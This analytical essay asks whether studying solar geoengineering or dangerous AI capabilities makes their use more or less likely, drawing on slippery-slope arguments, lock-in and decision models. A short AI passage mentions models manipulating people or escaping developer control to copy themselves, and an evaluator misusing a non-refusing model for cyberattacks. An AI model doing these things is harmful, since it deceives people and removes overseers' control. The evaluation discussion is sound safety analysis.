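# Whether studying a risky technology tends to deter or enable its use

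## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Governments, companies and scientists sometimes study technologies that could do great harm if used. People who think about the governance of science have long disagreed about whether such study makes use more or less likely. Some think research helps to stop the use of a dangerous technology by uncovering its faults. Others think research makes use more likely by producing skills, equipment and groups with a stake in the technology. The dispute has come up over nuclear explosives, pathogens, the oceans and the weather. Today it is most active over AI models with dangerous abilities and solar geoengineering, the cooling of the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back to space.

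Two small experiments show the disagreement most clearly. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, is paying for a test in which a solar-powered glider would carry milligrams of limestone and other mineral dust into the stratosphere. The dust would stay in its container, and scientists would examine it back on the ground. According to ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling*, the programme should help the world make better decisions about cooling methods, and those decisions "could include deciding not to use them".

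In 2021 a group at Harvard University wanted to fly a balloon over northern Sweden to test its equipment, without releasing any particles. In a letter published by Geoengineering Monitor (2021), Greenpeace Sweden, Friends of the Earth and other groups asked the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation to pull out. They wrote that the danger "lies not in the research itself" but in a slippery slope towards deployment, and argued that nobody could judge the flight separately from the particle release it would prepare for. The Saami Council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* made the same demand, and the flight never took place.

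As physical events, the two tests are close to harmless. The quarrel is about what comes afterwards.

Supporters of field tests differ about what they want from them. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) reports that some proponents expect outdoor experiments to show that a method is useful and to calm its critics, which is a different aim from looking for faults. The claim that research deters use makes most sense for open-ended research, which could find the technology either safe and effective or harmful and useless. Symes, ARIA's programme director, describes his programme as open-ended in this way in *Exploring Options for Actively Cooling the Earth* (2024), and counts ruling an option out as a success.

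### Solar geoengineering and dangerous-capability research

The most studied form of solar geoengineering (also called solar radiation modification, or SRM) is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft or balloons would spread fine reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, most likely by releasing sulphates or sulphur dioxide, a gas that forms them. The idea comes from volcanic eruptions such as Mount Pinatubo's in 1991, which temporarily cooled the planet. *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?* (O'Loughlin and Visioni, 2025) explains that the cooling lasts only as long as someone keeps injecting particles, because they settle out. The greenhouse gases would remain, so a sudden stop would let the masked warming return quickly. Climate models consistently show that the method would lower the average temperature, but their results differ on much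 else, including regional rainfall and the ozone layer. *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025) describes the method as potentially quick and cheap, and warns that it could shift monsoons and leave some regions better off and others worse.

Dangerous-capability research on AI studies whether a model can do something seriously harmful. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, gave the field much of its vocabulary. Their list of dangerous capabilities includes breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, helping to build weapons, and escaping the developer's control to run copies elsewhere. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has such an ability, while an alignment evaluation tests whether it is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. Developers run capability evaluations before release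 and often invite outsiders to run them too, under tight restrictions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, testers can miss a real danger or overstate one.

These evaluations are meant to restrain developers. Shevlane and colleagues want worrying results to delay a training run or stop a release. Under Amazon's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), senior leaders review the evaluation of a model's safeguards as part of "a go/no-go decision".

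### Where research ends

In this report, research means finding out how something works and what it does. Development means building a usable version, and deployment means using it at scale for its purpose. For solar geoengineering, Symes adopts a European Commission definition of deployment as a deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate aimed at reducing warming. That definition depends on scale and aim, and neither clearly marks where deployment begins.

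*Building a field-wide plan for technical SAI research*, by the research organisation Reflective, sets out stages of increasing scale for the whole field. The first is models and laboratory work. The second is flights that each release roughly 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, so that scientists can watch particles form. The third is a release of about 25,000 tonnes over a season, perhaps repeated for several years. Reflective's *Supplementary methods* explains that the release must be this large for instruments to distinguish the plume from the background after months of dilution. The last stage is monitored, deliberate cooling. The work may stop at decision points between the later stages, and Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, writes that if the method proves a bad idea the plan "will have done its job".

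In the models that Reflective uses, each million tonnes injected per year cools the planet by 0.07 to 0.17 °C. The seasonal release of 25,000 tonnes, even if repeated indefinitely, would therefore cool it by a few thousandths of a degree at most. Nobody would call the release deployment based on an effect that small. But it would be 2,500 times the size of one of the earlier flights, and whoever carried it out would have learned to run an injection campaign.

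*Can we test geoengineering?* (MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues, 2011) used a climate model to estimate how large and how long a test would have to be to show how the climate responds. The model varied sunlight in cycles of 2 to 64 years to see how soon the response would stand out from natural variation. A ten-year test at about a tenth of the strength needed to offset doubled carbon dioxide could put a useful upper limit on the temperature response. A test more than twice as strong would still need several decades to measure that response to within 25 per cent. The effect on rainfall is even harder to measure, because rainfall reacts differently to a short test than to sustained cooling. The researchers acknowledge that a test on this scale "could accurately be described as sub-scale deployment".

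Small tests can expose small-scale faults, such as particles that clump or damage ozone, but they cannot directly reveal a disrupted monsoon. O'Loughlin and Visioni accept this, and defend small experiments as a way to improve the climate models needed to answer the larger questions. This matters for the claim that research deters use, because harmless tests can provide only indirect evidence of the faults that would matter most to a government.

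Classifying experiments by their aim is no easier than classifying them by scale. O'Loughlin and Visioni separate scientific experiments, which reduce uncertainty in models, from feasibility tests, which show whether equipment can do its job, and give an example that is both. Whether a nozzle can spray sea salt fine enough to brighten clouds is an engineering question, but a negative answer would also change what modellers simulate. SRM360's *Outdoor SRM Experiments* describes a 2011 experiment on aerosols and clouds that its team never labelled geoengineering, though anyone planning to brighten clouds could use its findings. The European Commission's scientific advisers responded to this problem by classifying experiments by size. SRM360 reports that they recommended a moratorium on deployment and on large outdoor experiments, while allowing small, controlled ones under the right conditions.

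AI partly reverses the usual order. Developers train a general-purpose model and only then find out everything it can do. Shevlane and colleagues point out that dangerous skills can appear even if nobody sought them. Much of the research therefore examines a model that already exists in usable form. Deployment here means making the model available, in a product or through an interface for programmers. It can also be gradual, as when a developer releases a model to a few users and learns from what happens. "Use" also has two easily confused senses, a company's release of a model and a criminal's use of its dangerous ability, perhaps months later.

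### Three questions in one

"Does research make use more likely?" can mean at least three things. It can be about the chance that anyone uses the technology at all, the chance that someone uses it harmfully, or the quality of the decision about using it. Many arguments that settle one of these questions are presented as settling another.

A hypothetical case shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a technology is as likely to be harmful as sound, and nobody knows which. Without research, there is a 20 per cent chance that some government would use it in an emergency, whether it is harmful or sound. Now suppose research largely settles which it is, and governments heed the findings. They use a sound technology 60 per cent of the time and a harmful one 4 per cent of the time. In a third version, the research also creates a group of scientists, firms and officials who gain if the programme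 continues, and they get a harmful technology used 30 per cent of the time.

| | No research | Research that governments heed | Research that builds a constituency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any use | 20% | 32% | 45% |
| Chance of harmful use | 10% | 2% | 15% |
| Chance that a sound technology goes unused | 40% | 20% | 20% |

In the middle column, research makes use more likely but harmful use much less likely. Someone who counted only deployments would judge the research a failure.

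The general form is short. Let *h* be the chance that the technology is harmful and *u* the chance of use without research. Let *s* and *b* be the chances of use after research if the technology is in fact sound or in fact harmful. Research changes the chance of any use from *u* to (1 − *h*)*s* + *hb*, and the chance of harmful use from *hu* to *hb*. Harmful use becomes rarer exactly when *b* is smaller than *u*. (Research may also make the technology safer, which lowers *h* and complicates the sum.)

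Much of the dispute is about *u*. If nobody could use the technology without the research, *u* is zero, and research can increase harmful use but cannot reduce it. The case for deterrence therefore assumes that people might use the technology in ignorance. Bodansky and Parker (2021), in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, an essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, write that without safe experiments, "panicked states might take a leap of faith". The climate scientists Pierrehumbert and Mann (2025), in a passage from *The UK's gamble on solar geoengineering is like using aspirin for cancer* that O'Loughlin and Visioni quote, warn instead that even small trials risk developing a technology that somebody else might deploy. For stratospheric aerosol injection, *u* is probably above zero, since O'Loughlin and Visioni report broad scientific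 agreement that the method is feasible. But a feasible method may still need development, and Reflective's plan devotes a whole track of work to aircraft, delivery systems and supply chains.

The quality of the decision is harder to quantify. A decision improves when the people making it understand its likely effects, hear from those it will affect, and can change course. It may still turn out badly through bad luck, and more knowledge does not automatically improve it. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes two studies of how governments might negotiate over climate cooling, in which strategic competition and sovereignty tended to outweigh concern for the climate, and scientific experts were often overlooked. Bodansky and Parker grant that research may uncover new uncertainties without resolving the old ones. They would count even that as a gain, because it might stop a frightened government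 from believing in an easy fix.

### Whose use, and what kind of study

ARIA states that it is neither deploying these methods nor funding research to facilitate their deployment. This promise does not bind a rival state, a company, or a British government twenty years from now. The letter to the Swedish Space Corporation was chiefly about such users, and its signatories doubted that anyone could hold such a technology in reserve as a "plan B". ARIA also requires its teams to publish all their experimental data, which lets critics check the work but gives the same data to anyone else who wants them.

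Writers disagree about how much a rival matters. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, sees states and companies increasingly pursuing the research for strategic advantage. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature. Both may be right if the plausible users are powerful states rather than lone actors. Private companies are also involved. Talati writes that the start-up Stardust Solutions has raised $60 million to develop its own particle and sell the technology to governments. Stopping a public programme would not stop that effort, and Talati fears that research which cannot succeed in the open will move to companies and militaries.

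AI has the same range of possible users, plus evaluators. Charnock and colleagues observe that an evaluator who works for several companies could carry know-how from one to another. A malicious evaluator with access to a version of the model that never refuses requests could use it for a cyberattack.

The kind of study matters because each kind produces something different. Paper analysis, including climate simulation, produces forecasts and perhaps a design. Laboratory work adds materials and technique. A field test adds experience of operating outdoors and sets a precedent. SRM360 cites governance experts who think that opponents react less to any environmental effect than to the "symbolic act of going outside". A prototype provides equipment that the next user can take over. One British team planned in 2012 to pump water up a one-kilometre hose hanging from a balloon, a scaled-down version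 of a system for delivering particles. The test would have taught people more about how to deploy such a system than about whether to deploy it. In software, the step from prototype to finished tool can be very short because copying takes almost no effort.

### What could count as evidence

Argument can identify possible ways for research to enable or deter a technology's use, and it can expose hidden premises, such as an assumed value for *u*. But it can't establish how often each of these ways occurs. Formal models make the premises exact, but changing one number can reverse the result, as the table above shows.

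Programme histories record real decisions by real people, but they lack the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the research. Bodansky and Parker offer Britain as a case against the slippery slope. The Royal Society recommended a large research programme in 2009, the government funded three projects, and by 2014 these had ended without renewal. Four years after their essay appeared, ARIA announced 22 projects worth £56.8 million, some of them outdoors, as Symes (2026) recounts in *Exploring Climate Cooling*. The British record alone cannot settle whether the slippery slope is real. A critic can now argue that the slide towards deployment had only paused, while a defender can reply that rising temperatures revived the interest and that funding research is still not deployment.

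Observers can follow the argument over solar geoengineering as it happens, but no state has yet deployed the method at scale, so the disputed outcome is still unknown. Counting many cases avoids relying on the oddities of any single programme, but it introduces selection bias, the error that arises when the cases examined are not a fair sample. A technology that researchers dropped after a few discouraging months leaves little for a historian to find, and a secret programme may leave nothing. AI developers provide a faster record, because they test and release models so often that one can look for decisions that followed a bad result. But the companies choose much of what they publish about those decisions, and a firm that holds back a model may have commercial reasons as well as safety ones.

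## Why research might lead to use, and the replies

Research can make harmful use more likely only if something keeps a programme going despite findings that should stop it. Philosophers and legal scholars have proposed several such forces, mostly in work on solar geoengineering.

In *Ethics and Intentional Climate Change*, the philosopher Jamieson (1996) gave two reasons why research might lead to use. The first is a "cultural imperative" to do whatever can be done, which makes anyone who opposes a new technology look like a Luddite. The second is that a research programme creates a community of experts who gain if the technology goes ahead, and governments turn to those experts for advice. The experts tend to promise good results, and officials find it hard to refuse them. By the time anyone examines the social and ethical problems, society may already have committed itself to the technology.

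Jamieson says the influence of researchers is well documented in medicine, and cites his own earlier essay on the artificial heart. He supports the cultural imperative with little more than the remark that technologies "often seem to develop a life of their own". Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes a more plausible version from the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who write that technology may not drive history, but influential people believe that it does, and their belief has consequences. For example, an official who thinks a technology is coming anyway has a reason to pursue it early.

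Despite these concerns, Jamieson thought that climate engineering might one day be the lesser evil, and he wanted research to continue if ethical review accompanied it at every step. In a statement on a campaign website, Jamieson (2022) wrote that the issues he had raised still lacked an adequate answer.

In *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, Gardiner (2010) replied to Ralph Cicerone, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who had proposed that scientists study geoengineering freely but agree among themselves not to test or deploy it. Gardiner doubted that such an agreement would last, because "big projects that are started tend to get done". People want to justify what they have already spent, and a new programme usually comes with institutions whose job is to promote it. The best time to stop a project may therefore be before anyone has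 invested in it or set up institutions to promote it. Gardiner cites only Jamieson for the claim about big projects, so his essay adds little independent evidence to Jamieson's.

In *The Missing Pieces of Geoengineering Research Governance*, the legal scholar Lin (2016) shifted the concern from single experiments to the whole research effort. Even if each test is harmless, together they may produce lock-in, a state in which a technology has become very hard to abandon, whatever its merits. Lin describes a social form, in which investment creates scientific and commercial interests, and a cognitive form, in which attention to one method crowds out the alternatives. Lin also reports a warning from the Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative, a partnership that included Britain's Royal Society, that even safe, basic research could create a scientific lobby for deployment. Later writers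 often credit this warning to Lin.

Lin illustrates lock-in mainly with the world's dependence on fossil fuels. This is weak evidence about research programmes, which have grants and a few laboratories behind them rather than power stations, pipelines and billions of customers. The same problem affects the evidence for technological momentum, the tendency of a technical programme to become harder to stop as money, skills and organisations gather around it. The historian Thomas Hughes developed the idea in *Networks of Power* (1983), a study of electricity systems that people had already built. Even in these systems, according to Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), he thought that social pressures and constraints shaped the course of technology along with technical possibilities. American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*,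 an interview with Hughes, recounts how small-town councils in Victorian England held up electrification for many years, which suggests that people can resist momentum, at least early on.

### Five ways down the slope

In *The Slippery Slopes of Climate Engineering Research*, Tang (2023) sorted these mechanisms into five pathways from research to deployment. This is useful because each pathway should leave different evidence for an outsider to look for.

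Tang groups falling cost with sunk cost, though they work differently. Practice makes equipment cheaper and better, which gives a government a real reason to use it. With sunk cost, people mistakenly treat money already spent as a reason to continue. A falling price per tonne of particles delivered would be a sign of the first effect. Funders renewing a programme after a bad result, and defending the renewal by citing what they had already spent, would be a clear sign of the second.

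Normalisation means that an idea gradually comes to seem less strange. Gardiner recalls a broad consensus against manipulating the climate that lasted for most of three decades, until the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen reopened the debate in 2006 with an article on sulphur injection. In 2025 Talati described the idea as having moved from the margins into a "more visible and contested space". A stronger sign of normalisation would be official climate plans that list the method beside emissions cuts without arguing for it. But the planet also warmed over those years, and warming makes drastic measures look more reasonable whether or not anyone studies them, so growing acceptance alone doesn't show that research caused it.

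Research can also shift power towards those who want the technology. The British balloon test planned for 2012 is a small example. Lin reports that several of the project's researchers had applied for a patent on the mechanism, and the discovery of the application helped to get the test cancelled. An observer could look for overlap between the people who would profit from a technology and the people who advise on it. David Keith, a prominent supporter of field research, takes the danger seriously and, as Lin notes, called institutional lock-in a "strong argument" against even low-risk experiments.

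Research can lead to use through hype. Bold claims attract funding, and those who receive it must make further claims to keep it coming. The sign of hype is a gap between what advocates say and what anyone has measured. Gardiner found such a gap in the claim that aerosol injection is cheap, which counted the cost of getting sulphur into the stratosphere but ignored the cost of side effects. He compares this to deciding whether to have brain surgery based on the price of the knife. Hype may be the least dependable route to deployment, though, because disappointed funders can leave quickly.

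Tang's remaining pathway is incremental progress, in which each step looks small compared with the last and nobody ever clearly decides to deploy. If this were happening, teams would probably justify a larger test mainly by the safety of the previous one and say little about what they would learn from it. Research on stratospheric aerosols is especially vulnerable to this because the most informative test may be sustained, full-scale use. But the jump from small flights to a seasonal release in Reflective's plan would be hard to make unnoticed.

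Tang claims only that the future is too uncertain to dismiss any of the five, though they may look unlikely at present and none is guaranteed to occur. Tang also distinguishes slippery slopes from lock-in, which other writers conflate. A slippery slope is a process, and lock-in is a state it may lead to, in which a technology has become entrenched in society. From this Tang surprisingly concludes that creating some lock-in deliberately, early on, is better than leaving the feedback loops unchecked. This makes most sense if the lock-in applies to a chosen arrangement, such as a strict testing regime that later governments would find hard to undo.

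### Is the argument any good?

The philosopher Callies (2019), in *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?*, set the argument out in a form that can be checked:

1. If we research stratospheric aerosol injection, the research will lead to deployment.
2. We have decisive moral reasons not to deploy it.
3. Therefore we ought not to research it.

Callies also considers a modest version of the argument, based on "serious" rather than "decisive" reasons against deployment. He accepts that there are serious reasons, such as harmful side effects and a lack of respect for nature. But the modest version fails because people often have serious reasons on both sides of a choice, and only decisive reasons would establish the conclusion.

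Callies then questions both premises of the decisive version. He answers the claim that research leads to deployment by pointing out that most drug compounds never reach development and that South Africa built a nuclear bomb and then dismantled it. On the moral premise, he agrees that deploying now would be wrong, given how little anyone knows, but hardly anybody proposes that. The question is whether deployment would be wrong in every future, including a much hotter one, and he thinks further research may be the only way to find out.

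Callies's examples refute the opening premise that research will lead to deployment, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that research makes deployment more likely. A drug may fail because a regulator can refuse it, and Callies himself complains that geoengineering research had no regulator. His case therefore supports creating a regulator more than it shows that research is unlikely to lead to deployment.

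Andow (2023), in *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments*, thinks Callies has refuted a version of the slippery slope argument that is hardly worth defending. Jamieson did use the word "inexorably", but Andow finds it difficult to take any claim of inevitability literally. On his reading, the real worry is that the process leading from research to a decision will be insensitive to moral objections. Ideally, research lets a society discover the problems and act on them, but critics fear that the problems will be found but won't affect the decision, or that nobody will look for them properly.

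Andow builds this into a precautionary argument. Its premises are that there is a "credible threat" that a serious, unregulated research programme will create such momentum and end in catastrophe, and that the right response to such a threat is to take precautions, which can include not doing the thing that poses it. The conclusion is that nobody should establish such a programme unless effective regulation can counter the momentum. Andow claims only that this is the best form of the argument, and does not defend its premises. But this form changes which evidence is relevant. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported in 2022 that there was "low agreement" on whether research would create a slippery slope. Andow replies that the panel answered the wrong question, since a threat can be credible even if experts disagree about whether it will come true.

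This fixes the weakest part of the argument, but governments' insensitivity to evidence does not by itself make research dangerous. Suppose that without research a government would use a technology 20 per cent of the time, whether it is harmful or sound, and that controversy over a research programme makes governments so wary that they use it only 10 per cent of the time, whatever the findings. Their decisions still ignore the evidence, yet harmful use has halved. The argument works only if governments ignore bad news and research also makes them more willing or able to go ahead.

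A second difficulty with precaution is that ignorance could also lead to reckless use, as Lin acknowledges. If we must avoid anything that poses a credible threat of catastrophe, the principle seems to forbid both doing the research and not doing it. Andow partly avoids this problem because he asks for regulated research rather than ignorance. But his principle gives no guidance if effective regulation proves impossible or comes too late. Someone would then have to judge which threat is greater, and the appeal of a precautionary argument was that nobody would have to make that judgement.

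Governments that ignore evidence are also a problem for the view that research deters use. Gardiner mentions scientists who expect research to show that no good geoengineering method exists, and who support it because they think this finding would keep politicians from deploying one anyway. He answers that they are relying on new science to overcome political forces that existing science has failed to overcome. Bad news can't deter a government that won't listen to it, so research matters in such cases mainly if it gives the government an ability it would otherwise lack.

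### Detecting lock-in, and the ruthless user

In *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in?*, the political theorist McKinnon offers a stricter test of when a threat deserves precaution. Borrowing from the philosopher Henry Shue, she asks whether the possible loss is massive, whether people understand the mechanism that would cause it, and whether the conditions for that mechanism are accumulating.

The massive loss she has in mind is termination shock, the rapid return of hidden warming if war or sabotage interrupted a long deployment. The mechanism is lock-in, which she traces to several kinds of feedback. An established programme makes it harder for better alternatives to start, and it improves with practice that they don't get. People adjust to what exists, and children born after the sky has been altered may never miss the old one. Countries also respond to each other's programmes by speeding up their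 own, as in the nuclear arms race. She writes that whether the conditions for lock-in are accumulating is an empirical question and far from settled, but she cites some evidence that the framing of early assessments had already narrowed the options people considered.

Since nobody knows whether research will lead to lock-in, McKinnon asks for two provisions in any scheme that encourages research. Someone must watch continuously for signs of lock-in, and someone must be able to slow or close a programme easily when the signs appear. That could mean withdrawing funds, refusing ethical approval or, later, banning large field experiments by treaty. She would exempt no research in advance, not even computer modelling. She does not call for a moratorium, and she thinks present institutions would have to change a great deal to meet her standard.

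A good outcome would not excuse research without safeguards. McKinnon imagines a world that starts researching a climate intervention without safeguards in 2020, deploys it in 2060, starts phasing it out in 2160 and has a stable climate by 2300. The people of 2300 could still complain that their ancestors had gambled with their lives, just as a drunk driver does wrong even if everyone gets home safely.

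McKinnon's most original point is her reply to the claim that untested technology is the greater danger. She argues that a ruthless regime might use the technology to entrench an unjust distribution of power and resources, and that a well-tested version could then be worse than an untested one because it would be more likely to work.

A method can be physically sound and still do harm because of who controls it, and research that fixes its faults then removes an obstacle to abuse. How much this matters for solar geoengineering depends on what the abuser wants. Lin cites the anthropologist Steve Rayner's argument that critics cannot easily call the method both uncontrollable and a good weapon, since a weapon needs precision. The regime McKinnon describes needs less precision than a weapon would, but it still needs an effect that favours it over others. Her point applies more strongly to technologies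 that a user can aim.

### A workshop's view of the slope

Bellamy and Healey (2018), in *‘Slippery slope’ or ‘uphill struggle’?*, brought 16 experts to London for a day to imagine how research would unfold. They came from government, industry, research funders, universities and campaigning groups. Most worked in Britain, and the others came from Germany, Brazil and India. Each group of four took two of four technologies and drew a timeline of research and governance over the next twenty years. Two of the technologies, stratospheric aerosols and the brightening of clouds at sea, reflect sunlight. The other two remove carbon dioxide, one by burning plant matter and storing the carbon, the other by filtering the gas from the air.

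In the timelines, carbon removal lacked money and, in most versions, had to wait for an effective global carbon price. Both groups that considered stratospheric aerosols expected research to continue, mostly as computer modelling and work on governance. One thought the side effects and the problem of compensating those harmed were serious enough to rule the method out, and doubted that anyone would use it. The other argued that further research would increase uncertainty rather than knowledge. Both expected any deployment to provoke a formal international moratorium. Bellamy and Healey concluded that the field faced more an "uphill struggle" than a slippery slope, and that governments should find responsible ways to encourage research. They still wanted flexibility built in, in case research did lead towards deployment.

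The exercise records what a small number of informed people found plausible in the late 2010s. Only eight of them discussed stratospheric aerosols, and much of the difficulty they described concerned carbon removal, whose critics worry less that research will lead to use. The aerosol scenarios also included routes to use that hardly depend on a research programme. One group thought that a small island state might deploy aerosols as an act of civil disobedience, and that China could deploy them at short notice because of its experience with modifying the weather.

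A more basic reason the workshop can't settle the matter is that momentum, as Gardiner and Lin describe it, builds after the money and institutions arrive. Research in a field with little of either will look like a struggle, even if momentum would build quickly with more of both. Since the workshop, ARIA and Stardust Solutions have brought new money into the field, so the early stages of research have become easier.

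### Brakes

Callies recommends three ways to keep research from sliding into unjustified use. The simplest is a stage gate, which requires a regulator's approval before a project moves from the laboratory to field trials, or from trials to limited deployment. The World Health Organization proposed such a system for testing genetically modified mosquitoes. If the regulator's panel decides by majority vote, a well-organised research constituency may need to persuade only about half its members, but if the vote must be unanimous, a single doubter can hold up the project.

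The cancelled balloon test is an example of such a gate. Lin describes how a panel of scientists and social scientists reviewed the project against five criteria, one of which required the researchers to describe future uses and their effects. At a workshop, members of the public doubted that spraying 150 litres of water would teach enough to justify the test, noticed that it seemed to assume further research, and wanted international rules. The panel told the researchers to reflect on such concerns before going ahead. The patent application then added a conflict of interest, and the test never took place. Critics still thought the review was inadequate. Lin concludes that overseers must be independent of the researchers, and doubts that other geoengineering scientists can review the work impartially.

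Keith, Edward Parson and Granger Morgan suggested opposed research teams. A blue team would look for the best way to develop and deploy the technology, and a red team would look for flaws in its work. The red team would have a professional interest in finding problems, which nobody has in an ordinary programme. But the blue team would still be producing a deployable design, and it could try to fix every fault the red team found. If nobody has the authority to stop the programme, the exercise may only improve the technology.

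Callies considers public involvement the most important of his proposals, because insiders may fail to halt research when they should. It could range from a public comment period to a formal role for public bodies in the decision. Jamieson wanted outside scrutiny to begin earlier, with the choice of what to study and how much to spend. His model was the Human Genome Project, which devoted four to six per cent of its budget to ethical, legal and social studies. Such funding pays for scrutiny but gives nobody the power to block research, and the critics' central fear is that objections will be heard without anyone having to act on them. Limits on one country's programme also do not restrain anyone who reads its published results, which is why Gardiner distrusted a moratorium among scientists.

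## What formal models say about research and later use

Callies and others want mechanisms that would stop a technology once research has found it harmful. A simple calculation shows that how reliable those mechanisms need to be depends on what people would do if the research were not done.

Suppose a society will suffer damage of 100 if it does nothing. A new technology would cut the damage to 40 if it is safe, but raise it to 200 if it is harmful. If the chance that it is safe is *q*, the expected damage from using it without research is 40*q* + 200(1 − *q*). That is below 100 only if *q* is above 0.625, so a sensible user goes ahead only when *q* exceeds that value. Now suppose research would show for certain whether the technology is safe, and the user would act on the finding.

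At *q* = 0.5, the user would not have used the technology without research. Research raises the chance of use from 0 to 0.5, because half the time it shows that the technology is not harmful, and expected damage falls from 100 to 70. At *q* = 0.8, the user would have used the technology anyway. Research lowers the chance of use from 1 to 0.8, because one time in five it shows that the technology is harmful, and expected damage falls from 72 to 52. Whether research makes use more or less likely therefore depends on what the user would have done without it.

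Critics worry that research finding a technology harmful won't stop anyone from using it. Let *m* be the chance that someone uses the technology despite such a finding, whether because of institutional momentum or for some other reason.

| | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice without research | Hold back | Go ahead |
| Expected damage without research | 100 | 72 |
| Expected damage with research that users heed | 70 | 52 |
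| Expected damage if users may ignore bad news | 70 + 50*m* | 52 + 20*m* |
| Research does net harm if | *m* is above 0.6 | never |

At *q* = 0.8, research can't do net harm, because a user who ignores the findings does what they would have done anyway. At *q* = 0.5, bad news could fail to stop a harmful technology more than half the time and the research would still be worth having. This tolerance depends heavily on the size of the harm. If harmful use caused damage of 1,000 instead of 200, research at *q* = 0.5 would do net harm once *m* passed about 0.07.

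The gain at *q* = 0.5 comes entirely from people using a safe technology they would otherwise have avoided. Any *m* above zero still makes harmful use more common, so someone who cares only about preventing harmful use would reject even research that lowers total damage.

### Three generations with different priorities

The research in this example always helps if users heed the findings. More generally, decision theory shows that a rational person normally can't expect to do worse by getting free information before acting, since they can always ignore it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists known exceptions. One, which Jack Hirshleifer described in 1971, arises when other people react to the information. Another arises when a person's later choices won't follow their earlier plan. Both matter for a technology that one generation studies and another may use.

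*Are there reasons against open-ended research into solar radiation management?* (Quaas et al., 2017) models three generations. The first decides whether to research solar geoengineering. The second decides how much to spend on cutting emissions, which lowers the chance of severe climate change. It can also do the research if the first generation did not. The third finds out how bad the climate has become and decides whether to deploy. In the model, all three generations agree on when deployment is worthwhile, and the research gives a definite answer, good or bad.

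In the main version of the model, research is cheap enough that the second generation always does it if the first has not. The third generation therefore always knows whether the technology is safe, and never deploys a harmful one. Early research only changes what the second generation knows when it sets its emission cuts. If it knows that the technology is safe, it cuts less, because its successors will have a remedy. Severe climate change then becomes more likely, and so does deployment. For example, if there is an even chance that the technology is safe, and the smaller cuts raise the chance of severe climate change from 40 to 60 per cent, the chance of deployment rises from 20 to 30 per cent.

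Quaas and colleagues label this result, their Corollary 1, "slippery slope", but it is very different from the slope Jamieson feared. Their model has no lobby, and the third generation always rejects a harmful technology. Deployment becomes more common because people knowingly rely on something that works. For this reason, they deny that the corollary is in itself a reason against research.

The corollary also depends on the second generation's willingness to do the research. An appendix covers the case where it does none, so that the third generation may have to decide in ignorance. As in the simpler example, the effect of early research then depends on the default. Early research always makes deployment more likely if the third generation would otherwise hold back, but it can make deployment less likely if that generation would otherwise deploy. This happens most easily when the safe and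 harmful versions would do similar damage, because good news then hardly changes emission cuts, while bad news still prevents deployment.

In the main version of the model, the first generation can have good reason to refuse even free research, but only if two conditions both hold.

The first is hyperbolic discounting. Discounting gives less weight to later costs. Ordinary discounting reduces the weight by the same proportion with each generation, while hyperbolic discounting reduces it steeply at first and more gently afterwards. The first generation therefore wants the second to weigh the third generation's costs almost as heavily as its own, but when the second generation's turn comes, it gives its own costs much more weight. Quaas and colleagues illustrate the gap with two discount rates from climate economics and generations of 30 years. At 2 per cent a year, harm to the next generation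 counts 55 per cent as much as harm now, and at 0.1 per cent it counts 97 per cent as much.

A society can discount hyperbolically even if none of its members does. For example, if one citizen multiplies the weight by 0.9 for each generation and another by 0.3, their average weight is 0.6 for the second generation and 0.45 for the third, so the third counts three-quarters as much as the second. But when the second generation decides, the same averaging gives the third only 0.6 times the second's own weight. People often differ in how patient they are, so this condition is less unusual than it sounds.

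The second condition is low prudence. In this model, prudence describes how strongly the second generation increases its emission cuts when the outlook gets worse. The condition is that absolute prudence is less than absolute risk aversion, or −*p*‴/*p*″ < −*p*″/*p*′, where *p*(*A*) is the chance of severe climate change after spending *A* on cuts and the primes mark successive derivatives. When prudence is high, the second generation cuts emissions so much more after learning that geoengineering is harmful that the first generation wants the research after all.

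Quaas and colleagues analyse an extreme case that shows how the two conditions work together. Each dollar spent on cuts reduces the risk by the same amount, so the second generation cuts either fully or not at all. The damages of 100 and 40 from the earlier example can illustrate this, with *q* at 0.5 and full cuts costing 30. Without early research, the second generation expects its successors to suffer damage of 70 if it makes no cuts, since they will deploy only a safe technology. It weights this damage at 55 per cent, which gives 38.5, so it pays 30 to prevent it. If it knows that the technology is safe, it expects damage of 40, counts it as 22, and makes no cuts. The first generation weights the same damage at 97 per cent, which gives 38.8, and would have preferred the cuts. If research shows that the technology is unsafe, the first generation gains nothing to offset this loss, because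 the second generation would have made full cuts anyway. On average, early research leaves the first generation worse off by 4.4.

In this model, the first generation would refuse research to keep its successors worried enough to cut emissions. Nobody in the model deploys a harmful technology, so the refusal would not protect anyone from one. The strategy would fail if another country did the research and published it.

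The Kiel Institute's *Climate Change*, a summary of the work for general readers, quotes co-author Wilfried Rickels in favour of open-ended research, partly because prudence "is traditionally deemed a virtue". But according to the paper, prudence in this model depends mainly on the climate and on the technology for cutting emissions, so a government can't increase it by being careful.

### Successors biased towards use

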